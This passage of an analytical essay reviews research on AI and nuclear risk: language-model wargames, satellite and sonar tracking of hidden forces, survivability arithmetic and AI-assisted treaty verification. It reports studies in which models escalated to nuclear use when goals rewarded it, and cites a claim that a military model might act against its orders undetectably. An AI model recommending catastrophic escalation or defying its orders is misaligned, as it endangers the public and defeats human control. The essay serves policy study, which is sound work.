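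The table treats each choice as independent, but in a long game each move affects the next. A model can fall behind, lose trust in its opponent or run out of time, and most of this is missing when it answers a single question. The difference in counting also cannot explain why GPT-5.2 almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark but always did in Touchent's English runs, since the model made one decision at a time in both studies.

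The goals the models were given explain that contrast better. Touchent's instructions required the models to win and made a nuclear strike the surest way to do so. Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. Jensen and colleagues asked the models only to recommend a course of action and kept no score.

League and Dawson (2026) unexpectedly found the same possibility in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players wrote their own moves and set their own aims. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its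 own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether their results differ from Payne's because of the missing objective or because the models were free to write their own moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing these two features separately. These runs would be inexpensive and would show whether the earlier results came from the models or from the design of the games.

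In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that language models struggle to de-escalate because of the text they are trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer works explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials usually express their doubts in private. The training text therefore includes the public statements but leaves out most of the private doubts.

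Training text probably matters, and Touchent's results in Japanese are some evidence for this. But if the strategy books were the main cause, GPT-5.2 should have escalated in the benchmark too. More likely, models have learned both the logic of nuclear threats and the norm against nuclear use, and the task determines which one shapes the answer.

### What the tests leave out

None of the three nuclear studies had people play the same scenarios as the models. Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders were not playing a game that awards territory for escalating. The people-only cyber wargame can't fill the gap because it used a different crisis. Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline because experts disagree so much that it would have required a large and varied group. Measuring that disagreement would still be useful, because the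 models' inconsistency would look less alarming if experts were just as divided.

The tests also used general-purpose models with short instructions. A defence ministry's system would have its own instructions, classified documents and tools, any of which could change its advice. Jensen and colleagues cite a Washington Post report on Claude's central role in the American campaign in Iran in 2026, but nobody can infer from a public benchmark how a military version would behave in a nuclear crisis. Companies have since released newer models. Results for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro may not hold for their successors, so researchers would have to repeat the tests with each new version.

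Even a perfect test would not show whether models understand a crisis or are repeating what they have read. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that recommends restraint in a replay of the Cuban missile crisis may simply be drawing on accounts of how that crisis ended.

### From a model's advice to a human decision

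The effect of a model's tendency to recommend nuclear threats depends on how often leaders follow its advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 of 100 crises in which the leader would otherwise have made none. The model adds two threats if the leader follows that advice one time in ten, and ten threats if the leader follows it half the time. None of the three nuclear studies measured how often people follow such advice. *AI nuclear integration* describes survey experiments on automation bias in nuclear decisions, but one of them used language models in place of human participants, so it cannot show how officials would react.

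AI advice could also discourage escalation, since an angry or frightened leader might hesitate if a trusted system advised against a strike. The LessWrong essay imagines treaties that give a third party's AI system a veto over escalation but no power to start or increase it. The system would need to give the same answer each time and in every language, which current models often do not. It might also block retaliation after a real attack, and a rival that expected this would have less reason to fear attacking.

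*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* goes further and argues that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if states used such models in their armed forces, because a model might act against its orders and nobody could detect this beforehand. That overstates the problem for treaties that limit weapons, because inspectors can count a government's missiles regardless of what software it uses. The argument is stronger for promises about conduct in a crisis, since a rival cannot inspect the advice a leader receives.

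Rautenbach proposes nuclear wargames in which only some players have AI advice, which would directly measure how the advice affects people. Researchers already know what each model tends to recommend in the benchmark's scenarios, so they could reuse those scenarios and randomly assign officials to see a model's recommendation or none. If officials who saw a recommendation to make a nuclear threat were no more likely to choose one than officials who saw no recommendation, the models' tendencies would matter much less than the headlines suggest.

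## Calculations of whether AI can expose hidden nuclear forces

AI could also weaken nuclear restraint by helping an attacker find the weapons a country relies on for retaliation. No state has ever tried to destroy another's nuclear arsenal, so the evidence on whether AI would make this possible comes mostly from calculations based on what engineers know about satellites, sonar and missiles.

Whether AI can expose hidden nuclear forces matters for arms control because a treaty limit prevents a government from building more weapons than an enemy can destroy, which is the simplest protection against surprise attack. A government can accept a low limit if it expects most of its missiles to survive, but if it expects to lose nearly all of them, it will want a large force and be reluctant to tell anyone where it is.

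### How the weapons hide

Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks that can leave their garrisons in a crisis. An attacker may know how many trucks there are and where they park in peacetime, but it has to find each one again after they disperse.

Submarines have far more room to hide. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that American missile submarines can patrol within range of Russia across almost 300 million square kilometres, about four-fifths of the world's oceans.

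### Finding and hitting a mobile launcher

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to see it, look again before it has gone far, recognise it, and land a warhead on it before it moves away. Satellite cameras often fail at the first step because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30 percent of the time, and AI cannot find a launcher in an image where cloud hides it. Using weather records for 2021, Fetter and Sankaran found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases would all have been visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

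Radar works at night and through cloud. It can produce detailed images, or it can detect moving vehicles because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo. Detecting motion is difficult from orbit because the satellite's speed changes the frequency far more than a truck's does.

The next problem is the gap between satellite passes. The company Planet has 21 camera satellites that together pass over a given place about six times a day, and it plans up to 30 passes. Even then, the average gap would be 48 minutes, long enough for a truck at 60 kilometres an hour to drive 48 kilometres. AI can help choose where to look next, but closing the gap takes more satellites. MacDonald's 2021 MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated radar tracking of mobile launchers and found that tracking them would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

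Cost may be less of an obstacle now. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a small satellite surveys ground about 100 times more slowly than a large one, so roughly 2,100 would be needed to match the 21, at a cost of about $10 billion to $21 billion before launch. This comparison overstates what the small satellites can do, because slow vehicles are harder to detect with a small antenna.

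AI helps most with recognition, because there are too many images for people to examine. But Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program which mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 percent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This assumes about a million other vehicles per launcher, as in a search of a whole country. If the attacker could narrow the search to 10,000 vehicles per launcher, the same program would produce only one false target for each real one. Knowing where launcher crews usually go may therefore help the attacker as much as better software would.

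The defender can also make recognition harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary semi-truck. Researchers have also fooled image-recognition programs with tiny changes to a picture, sometimes without knowing how the program worked. In one US Air Force experiment, a program that performed well under ideal conditions was right only about 25 percent of the time when the viewing angle changed, while reporting 90 percent success. Image recognition has improved a great deal since that result became public in 2021, but no program can train on decoys that a rival keeps hidden until a war.

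Combining sources can make up for gaps in each. Several satellites can locate a radio transmitter by triangulation, and AI could match the signal to a radar track and an earlier photograph. A decoy would then have to look, move and transmit like a real launcher. Fetter and Sankaran think the defender could imitate the radio signals cheaply, using hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and AI-generated traffic. MacDonald (2023) writes in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier scholarship assumed crews would operate their launchers poorly, and argues that simple changes to crews' practices would keep the missiles survivable.

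AI helps least with the last step, destroying a truck-mounted missile launcher once it has been found. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and American ones cannot receive a new target after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the update. The attacker would therefore have to bombard everywhere the truck could have gone in that time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads if the truck must stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose between roads or leave them. At 36 warheads each, destroying 100 launchers would take 3,600 warheads, more than twice what New START allowed either side to deploy. An attacker would need far fewer with new missiles that could change course late in flight.

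Because an attack needs every step to work, improving one step has a limited effect. Suppose satellites see 95 percent of launchers, software recognises 95 percent of those, and the attacker keeps track of 95 percent of the ones it recognises. The attacker then knows where 86 percent of all the launchers are. Perfect recognition would raise that to only 90 percent.

### Finding a submarine

Radar satellites are little use against a deep, slow submarine, which makes no detectable waves on the surface at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres. Magnetic sensors can detect a steel hull, but the field weakens with the cube of distance, so making a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive increases its range only tenfold, from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that, with a range of 5 kilometres, scanning the American patrol area once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones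 or 100,000 underwater ones.

AI is more useful for passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the technologies that analysts most often say will expose submarines and found that only AI-assisted passive sonar could improve detection. He considers the improvement incremental and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. An earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, shows that he judged the AI from unclassified research, so a navy could have better AI.

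Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now". One obstacle is that a drone has to report what it hears. Bruce Jones of Brookings says in O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026) that physics limits how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with an underwater drone.

These findings are less reassuring for submarines that must pass through narrow waters. Fetter and Sankaran think a line of magnetic sensors could detect quiet submarines crossing a passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's underwater drones could become a growing problem for the US Navy, especially in places like the Taiwan Strait. At the same hearing, Rear Admiral Brookes (2026) described Chinese plans to link sensors in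 the air, on the surface and on the seabed to make enemy submarines withdraw. China also wants to protect its own missile submarines, and Stefanick (2025) argues that the technologies for hunting such submarines can help a country defend them.

Small fleets are also more exposed. If a country keeps one missile submarine at sea, a 10 percent chance of losing it is a 10 percent chance of losing everything the country has on patrol. Submarines in port are much easier to find, even for a country without advanced AI. Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones, anti-tank rockets*, reports that the navy is looking for better ways to protect its submarines and their shore bases.

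### How many launchers would survive

A simple model shows how better tracking affects a treaty limit. Suppose a country has N launchers, and an attacker has probability p of locating each one and probability k of destroying each one it locates. Each launcher then has probability pk of being destroyed, and on average N(1 − pk) survive. If the losses are independent, the probability that none survives is (pk)^N.

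| Launchers | p | k | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | under one in a billion |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 3 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 29% |

A country could cut its force from 100 launchers to 50 and still be almost certain to be able to retaliate after the weaker attack. The same cut would raise its chance of losing every launcher in the stronger attack from 0.2 percent to about 5 percent. To keep an average of 19 launchers after the stronger attack, it would need to start with about 320. A government once comfortable with a limit of 100 would therefore have a reason to demand one three times as high.

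But a treaty also limits the attacker. An attacker that has 1,550 warheads and needs 36 for each launcher could bombard only 43 launchers. A treaty that halved its warheads would halve that number, which lowers k in the model. Low limits therefore become much more dangerous if tracking and missiles improve enough that an attacker needs only one or two warheads per launcher.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same software would search for every launcher and the crews would probably use the same decoys and procedures. Suppose the software has a 95 percent chance of working, in which case each launcher has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, and a 5 percent chance of being completely defeated by the decoys. The average number of survivors stays the same, but the risks to both sides are very different.

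| | 100 launchers | 50 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average survivors in either case | 6 | 3 |
| Chance that none survives, if losses are independent | 0.2% | 5% |
| Chance that none survives, if they share a cause | 35% | 57% |
| Chance that all survive, if they share a cause | 5% | 5% |

The defender now has about a one in three chance of losing all 100 launchers, and the attacker has a one in twenty chance of facing all of them. A cautious attacker would hold back because it could not know beforehand which would happen. Fetter and Sankaran point out that rivals may never practise with all their decoys in peacetime. A leader whose software reported 90 percent success might be less cautious.

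A mixed force of missile trucks and submarines reduces the danger, because software that spots trucks does not help anyone find submarines. If the chance of losing every truck is 35 percent and the chance of losing every submarine at sea is 10 percent, the chance of losing both is 3.5 percent, provided the causes are independent. But a single cyberattack on the command system could defeat both at once.

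### What missile defence adds

Missile defences could stop some of the missiles that survive a first strike. Suppose each of the 100 launchers carries one warhead and a defence intercepts half of those fired. If losses are independent, an average of three warheads would get through after the stronger attack, with about a 5 percent chance that none would. The defence would weaken the country's deterrent roughly as much as cutting its launchers from 100 to 50.

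This is why Chinese strategists object even to limited defences. Wu (2015), a Chinese specialist on nuclear strategy, wrote that a small American system could neutralise China's small long-range force. He acknowledged the argument that decoys can fool the current system, but said China also worried about what the United States might build later. The United States refuses to accept limits on missile defence, so China cannot rule out a better system.

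The Trump administration's Golden Dome plan has made this worry more concrete. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that it would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. These would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars and would have to be replaced as they fell out of orbit. They think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures, and that the system would still provoke destabilising responses. One countermeasure is the hypersonic glider, which flies at 40 to 50 kilometres, too low for the main American interceptors for defending large areas, which cannot hit anything below 100 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran therefore think gliders could strengthen deterrence, although many officials have described them as a threat to it.

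### A new era of counterforce?

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear forces. Accurate weapons threaten hardened silos, and better remote sensing threatens forces that rely on concealment. They recommend that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own arsenal. If they are right about the technology, following their advice would give rivals more reason to build more nuclear weapons.

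Lieber and Press's argument is most plausible for countries with small nuclear forces that rely mainly on trucks and silos. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Later work by Sanchez supports that objection, but it does not settle whether the United States could destroy a small force based mainly on trucks and silos.

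Edward Geist, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, questions whether AI favours the side doing the searching. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI could improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine". A defender could use it to design decoys, imitate radio traffic or feed false data to the enemy's sensors. The defender doesn't have to fool the attacker about everything, since a few surviving missiles can do enormous damage.

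Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and mutual deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, also doubt that AI will end second-strike capability. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers at the same time, disable the systems that command them, or stop the missiles that survived. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed them for 80,000 Hours, they warn that AI could still lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times.

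These arguments depend on the defender keeping up. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. This is a reasonable objection to studies that compare today's sensors with today's countermeasures, because a country far ahead might find a weakness before its rival knew it existed. But a lead in software would not shorten a missile's flight or make sound travel farther through water. It would be most dangerous where the defence is also mostly software, as with command networks, or where a rival's security depends on routines that the rival itself has not noticed.

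### Uncertain retaliation and China

For decades China accepted a level of vulnerability that American planners would have found alarming. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that China's DF-31 mobile missiles might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, though he doubted that a proposed American radar system could track them continuously. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in all three cases.

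Wu's explanation in *Certainty of Uncertainty* is that China relied on "first strike uncertainty", which required only that its enemy doubt a strike would destroy its whole nuclear force. In the survivor table, a force of 20 launchers has a 29 percent chance of being wiped out by the stronger attack, which would alarm most Western planners. But the attacker faces a 71 percent chance that at least one launcher survives and could strike a city, and few goals would be worth that risk.

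In the seminar *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu connects this policy to the nuclear taboo. Chinese leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of making them survivable, and emphasised the taboo in their thinking. A state that trusts others not to use nuclear weapons first can accept a smaller and less protected force. If that trust weakens while tracking improves, the state has two reasons to want more weapons.

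Wu's calculations stop in 2010. China's buildup since 2020 suggests that Beijing now wants more certainty, though it could also want greater status or more options in a war over Taiwan. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that threats to China's ability to retaliate could push it to expand its forces or adopt launch on warning, which means firing before enemy warheads arrive. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reported that concern about American missile defences also made China hesitate over a treaty to ban production of nuclear material for weapons, even though it officially supported negotiating one.

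### When fear matters more than the technology

A government has to plan around what it thinks a rival can do, and it may be wrong. Suppose the attacker can actually locate half of a country's 100 launchers and destroy 95 percent of those. About 52 would survive. If the country's planners believe the attacker can locate 99 percent, they will expect only six to survive and may build 320 launchers to be safe. The rival then sees that the arsenal has more than tripled and that about 168 launchers would survive its best attack. It may conclude that the country is preparing for something worse than retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that as it becomes more feasible to destroy nuclear forces preventively, all nuclear powers must assume a greater risk of losing theirs.

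Adopting launch on warning is quicker and cheaper than building more missiles, but it means acting within minutes on an alarm that may be false. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an American president would have to order the launch of silo-based missiles at least nine minutes before the attacking warheads arrived. In the Russian attack they examine, that deadline would give the president 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed an ordinary missile attack, but only two after it confirmed an attack by gliders.

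Mobile launchers create a different pressure, even if AI cannot track every one of them. An attacker that cannot follow the launchers once they disperse may still be able to detect crews preparing to leave their garrisons. In a severe crisis, it might see the few hours before they leave as its last chance to strike. The defender knows this, so it may send its launchers out earlier, or fire them if it thinks it has waited too long.

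Rivals cannot easily calm such fears. The United States could show China how many radar satellites and warheads it has, but it could not easily show that its software cannot find Chinese launchers. To prove that, the United States would have to reveal how the software works, which would help China evade it, and China would have to reveal where its launchers had been.

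## Theory and trials of AI in treaty verification

A country that fears for its missiles wants to hide them, but if it has agreed to limits, it also wants to count its rival's. New START's methods were a workable compromise between these aims for about nine years, and they are a useful standard for judging whether AI could balance them too.

### How the two sides checked New START

Under New START, Washington and Moscow each declared twice a year how many warheads they had deployed in total and how many were on the missiles at each base. Between declarations, they notified each other when missiles or launchers moved or changed status. Missiles and bombers carried unique identifiers. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Neither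 side was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites.

Inspectors then checked a sample of these declarations. Up to ten times a year, they could visit a base at short notice. The hosts said how many warheads each missile carried, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts showed them its front section under a cover so that they could count the warheads by the bumps. Liang and Kimball (2026) note in *New START on the Brink* that no earlier treaty had provided for counting warheads directly. The 1991 START treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of launcher, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Eight more inspections a year covered places such as missile storage and repair sites. By spring 2021, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New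 START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

Even ten visits a year can deter large-scale cheating if inspectors choose which missiles to check at random. Suppose a country has 300 deployed missiles and hides extra warheads on some of them. The table gives the chance that at least one check in a year finds a missile with extra warheads.

| Missiles with hidden warheads | 10 checks a year | 40 checks a year |
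|---|---|---|
| 30 of 300 | 65% | 99% |
| 3 of 300 | 10% | 33% |

Inspectors would probably catch a big violation within a year or two but could easily miss a small one. The United States has accepted that. It usually considers a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

The inspections also had gaps. After an inspection was announced, the hosts had an hour before they had to lock down the base. Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers out. Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on American Trident missiles could conceal more than eight warheads. Neither side could enter the other's warhead storage sites.

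### What ended in 2020, 2023 and 2026

New START inspections stopped in spring 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. By August 2022 Russia was arguing that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling, which Washington denied (the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). In 2023 the declarations and notifications stopped too.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the effects of losing declarations, inspections and notifications. American analysts had no agreed baseline without declarations, and could not confirm the number of warheads on a particular missile without inspections. The loss of notifications made it harder to follow smaller changes, such as warheads leaving service when a submarine goes in for long maintenance. Because of these gaps, the department could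 not certify that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit in 2024, and said Russia might have exceeded it "by a small number".

NIPP (2025), a Virginia think tank critical of arms control, called that phrase "obvious gaslighting", arguing that the United States could no longer monitor compliance. NIPP is partly right, because satellites cannot establish whether a small number of warheads has been added. But they can detect the cranes, convoys and many hours of work at base after base that adding hundreds would take. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control specialists, had expected that each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure about warheads over time.

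The treaty was providing little information by the time it expired in February 2026. But its expiry ended the legal right to ask for inspections again, the ban on interfering with satellites, and the commission for settling disputes, which Russia had refused to convene.

### Seeing enough, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals rarely agree to stop expensive arms races because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check that a base has no banned missiles may also show how best to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

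Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. The cheater forfeits the benefits of the deal, worth up to *S*, if the watcher catches it or if the new weapons appear. *G* is what it gains from having the weapons, compared with being punished. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the cheater will keep the deal only if

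[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

One invented example has a 20 percent chance of success, a deal worth 20 and a cost of 2. The watcher has to detect at least 25 percent of cheating if the weapons would bring a gain of 50, and about 88 percent if they would bring 100. Satellites that catch 30 percent of cheating would be enough in the first case, but the second would need inspectors.

Those inspectors also must not see too much. The more the watcher sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather use that advantage than keep the deal. Suppose that happens once it has enough access to detect 70 percent of cheating. The second deal requires detecting at least 88 percent, so no amount of access would satisfy both sides, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

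Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in stock, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

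After 1991 Iraq obstructed inspectors, and it continued to do so even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so letting inspectors into it would have exposed him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Negotiators can sometimes design a way around the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States wanted to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, until American officials realised they could not accept the same access to their own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

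The theory explains the end of New START less well. When Putin suspended the treaty in 2023, he complained that the West wanted to defeat Russia and was still trying to get into its nuclear facilities, which is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. But both countries had accepted the treaty's inspections for years. Better monitoring cannot make rivals willing to negotiate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical questions come second to whether rivals are open to a deal, and at present they do not seem to be.

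AI could affect both requirements in the model. If software can extract more information from satellite images, a state can detect more cheating without asking for access, and agreements that once required inspectors may no longer do so. The same software could also extract more targeting information from any access the other side grants. That would matter most to a country like China, which protects its mobile missiles by hiding them.

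### When a weapon looks like something harmless

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They examined how easily an outsider can tell military use of each technology from civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspections need to be closer when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they are riskier when the technology is in wide use, because inspectors will come across unrelated secrets.

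| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles: many ways to verify limits | Warships, aircraft: intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states have accepted | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Nuclear arms control has had the advantage of dealing with technology outside this zone. A missile silo is easy to distinguish from other structures, and digging one the size of an American Minuteman silo leaves about 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside the hole.

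### Inspection by appointment with a satellite

Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", a plan that takes advantage of how visible these weapons are. Russia and the United States would return to New START's limits, declarations and notifications, and promise again not to interfere with satellites. Each country would then make its weapons easier for the other to observe by satellite.

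In a remote inspection, the inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the hosts would open the silo door as a satellite passed over. They would also open the hatches of submarines in port. To let the inspectors count warheads, the hosts would take the cover off a missile's front section and leave the warheads in view for a few minutes. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry codes large enough to read from orbit, though crews could remove or hide a launcher's markings before going on patrol. Removable markings are a sensible compromise because they let a rival count launchers at their bases without helping it track them after they leave.

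AI would do the routine monitoring, using radar images to find and count the bombers at an air base, then directing a sharper camera to read their codes when the weather cleared. Morić and Korda demonstrate the first step with an algorithm that classified aeroplanes and helicopters in 2020 radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, but they do not report how often it was wrong.

At storage sites, a radar technique would compare two passes over the same ground. The two signals match closely if nothing has moved. A truck that crosses the site between passes disturbs the surface and reduces the match, even if no satellite detected the truck itself. The hosts could make movement easier to detect by covering roads with compacted sand, laying metal chains across them or putting concrete blocks in front of bunker doors. Software would alert an analyst to any unexpected change.

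The plan is weakest at counting warheads. From orbit, a decoy and a real warhead can look the same, so exposing a missile's front section gives only an upper limit on how many warheads it carries. It is also unclear whether a loaded silo can be distinguished from an empty one in commercial satellite images, the best of which show details of about 30 centimetres. In one image of a submarine with open hatches, the five bumps inside could be missiles or protective seals. A picture Trump tweeted in 2019 revealed that American spy satellites can capture details of 10 centimetres or less.

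Satellites also follow predictable orbits, so a cheater could work between passes. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass over more often than that to catch it. Moving a handful of warheads by truck is much quicker, and Morić and Korda accept that satellites would often miss it.

Morić and Korda write that their measures could in time provide as much transparency as New START's did. That seems right for launchers but too optimistic for warheads, since the State Department says that inspections and declarations supplied information that satellites alone could not. But remote checks disturb a base less than visits do, so a treaty could allow more of them. If each remote check were as reliable as a visit, going from 10 checks a year to 40 would raise the chance of catching the larger violation in the earlier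 table from 65 to 99 percent.

### How well the software works

Most published tests involve easier tasks than detecting violations of a nuclear treaty. In 2017 Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used a neural network to search almost 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. People working from the network's list of candidates took 42 minutes on average, compared with 60 hours for people searching unaided, and both were about 90 percent accurate. But the network had learned the sites' distinctive layout from known examples, and a government hiding missiles from inspectors would avoid building anything that looked similar.

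In two months of 2021, several independent teams revealed hundreds of new missile silos in northern China by studying commercial satellite images without AI software. Such images are also useful in diplomacy, because a government can show them to its rival and the public without revealing what its own satellites can do.

Seismic recordings are the main evidence for small underground nuclear tests. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. In 2019 Lisa Linville and colleagues trained neural networks on five years of recordings from Utah to separate earthquakes from explosions such as quarry blasts. The networks' labels matched those of human analysts more than 98 percent of the time. When the labels differed, the analysts' label was usually wrong, and correcting those errors raised the networks'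 accuracy above 99 percent.

Conditions in Utah were nearly ideal, with nearby instruments and thousands of labelled events, but nobody has thousands of recordings of secret nuclear tests. A cheater might also time a test to overlap with an earthquake. Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos reported in 2025 that an automated detector found a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time, but only 37 percent of the time when signals from an earthquake overlapped with it. The earthquake could be up to 250 kilometres and 100 seconds away from the explosion.

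Better software might therefore have helped assess the American accusation that China secretly tested a device in 2020, but the signals were so weak that it probably would not have settled the matter. Someone would have to visit the site, but the test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force.

Authentication, which means confirming that an object is a real warhead, would matter for a treaty that covered stored or dismantled weapons. New START never required it, and inspectors could use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. The US agency that maintains American warheads was considering "template matching" for a successor treaty. In this method, a device compares the radiation from an object with a recording from a genuine warhead and reports only whether they match. Machine learning suits that kind of comparison. In 2025 the South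 China Morning Post reported that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy had trained a neural network to make it, using simulated warhead components.

Training a neural network on simulations avoids showing anyone a real weapon, but the network may fail on real weapons, and testing this requires letting it measure some. Verifying that a site has no warheads is easier because inspectors don't need to handle any secret object. Morić and Korda propose starting with visits to storage sites that the owner has declared empty.

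### Ten false flags for every real one

When violations are rare, even excellent software would flag far more innocent sites than guilty ones. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites and one of them violates it. A program that catches 99 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other sites would flag about ten innocent sites and, almost certainly, the guilty one.

| | Sites | Expected flags |
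|---|---|---|
| In violation | 1 | 0.99 |
| Complying | 999 | 9.99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.98 |

About ten of the eleven flagged sites would be false alarms. The program would still be very useful because it cuts the number of sites to check from 1,000 to eleven, but people would have to determine which of the eleven is the real violation by looking at sharper images, consulting other intelligence or asking the owner.

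The same arithmetic makes most missile warnings false, but a warning officer has minutes to check, while inspectors usually have days or weeks. The problem for inspectors is the number of cases. If the program ran every week and made new errors each time, it would produce about 520 false flags a year, while New START allowed 18 inspections a year. A second, independent test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent sites would cut the false flags to about 26 a year, which is closer to what inspectors could manage.

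Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes already work in a similar way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* describes how they receive tips from national intelligence agencies, combine them with their own information and investigate the suspect site. An AI flag could serve as the tip. It would be much less useful between two countries that no longer allow visits or hold meetings where one can ask the other for an explanation. Morić and Korda consider a refusal to explain a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find on site, and countries with no way to ask for explanations would lose that sign.

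### Fooling the software, and doubting it

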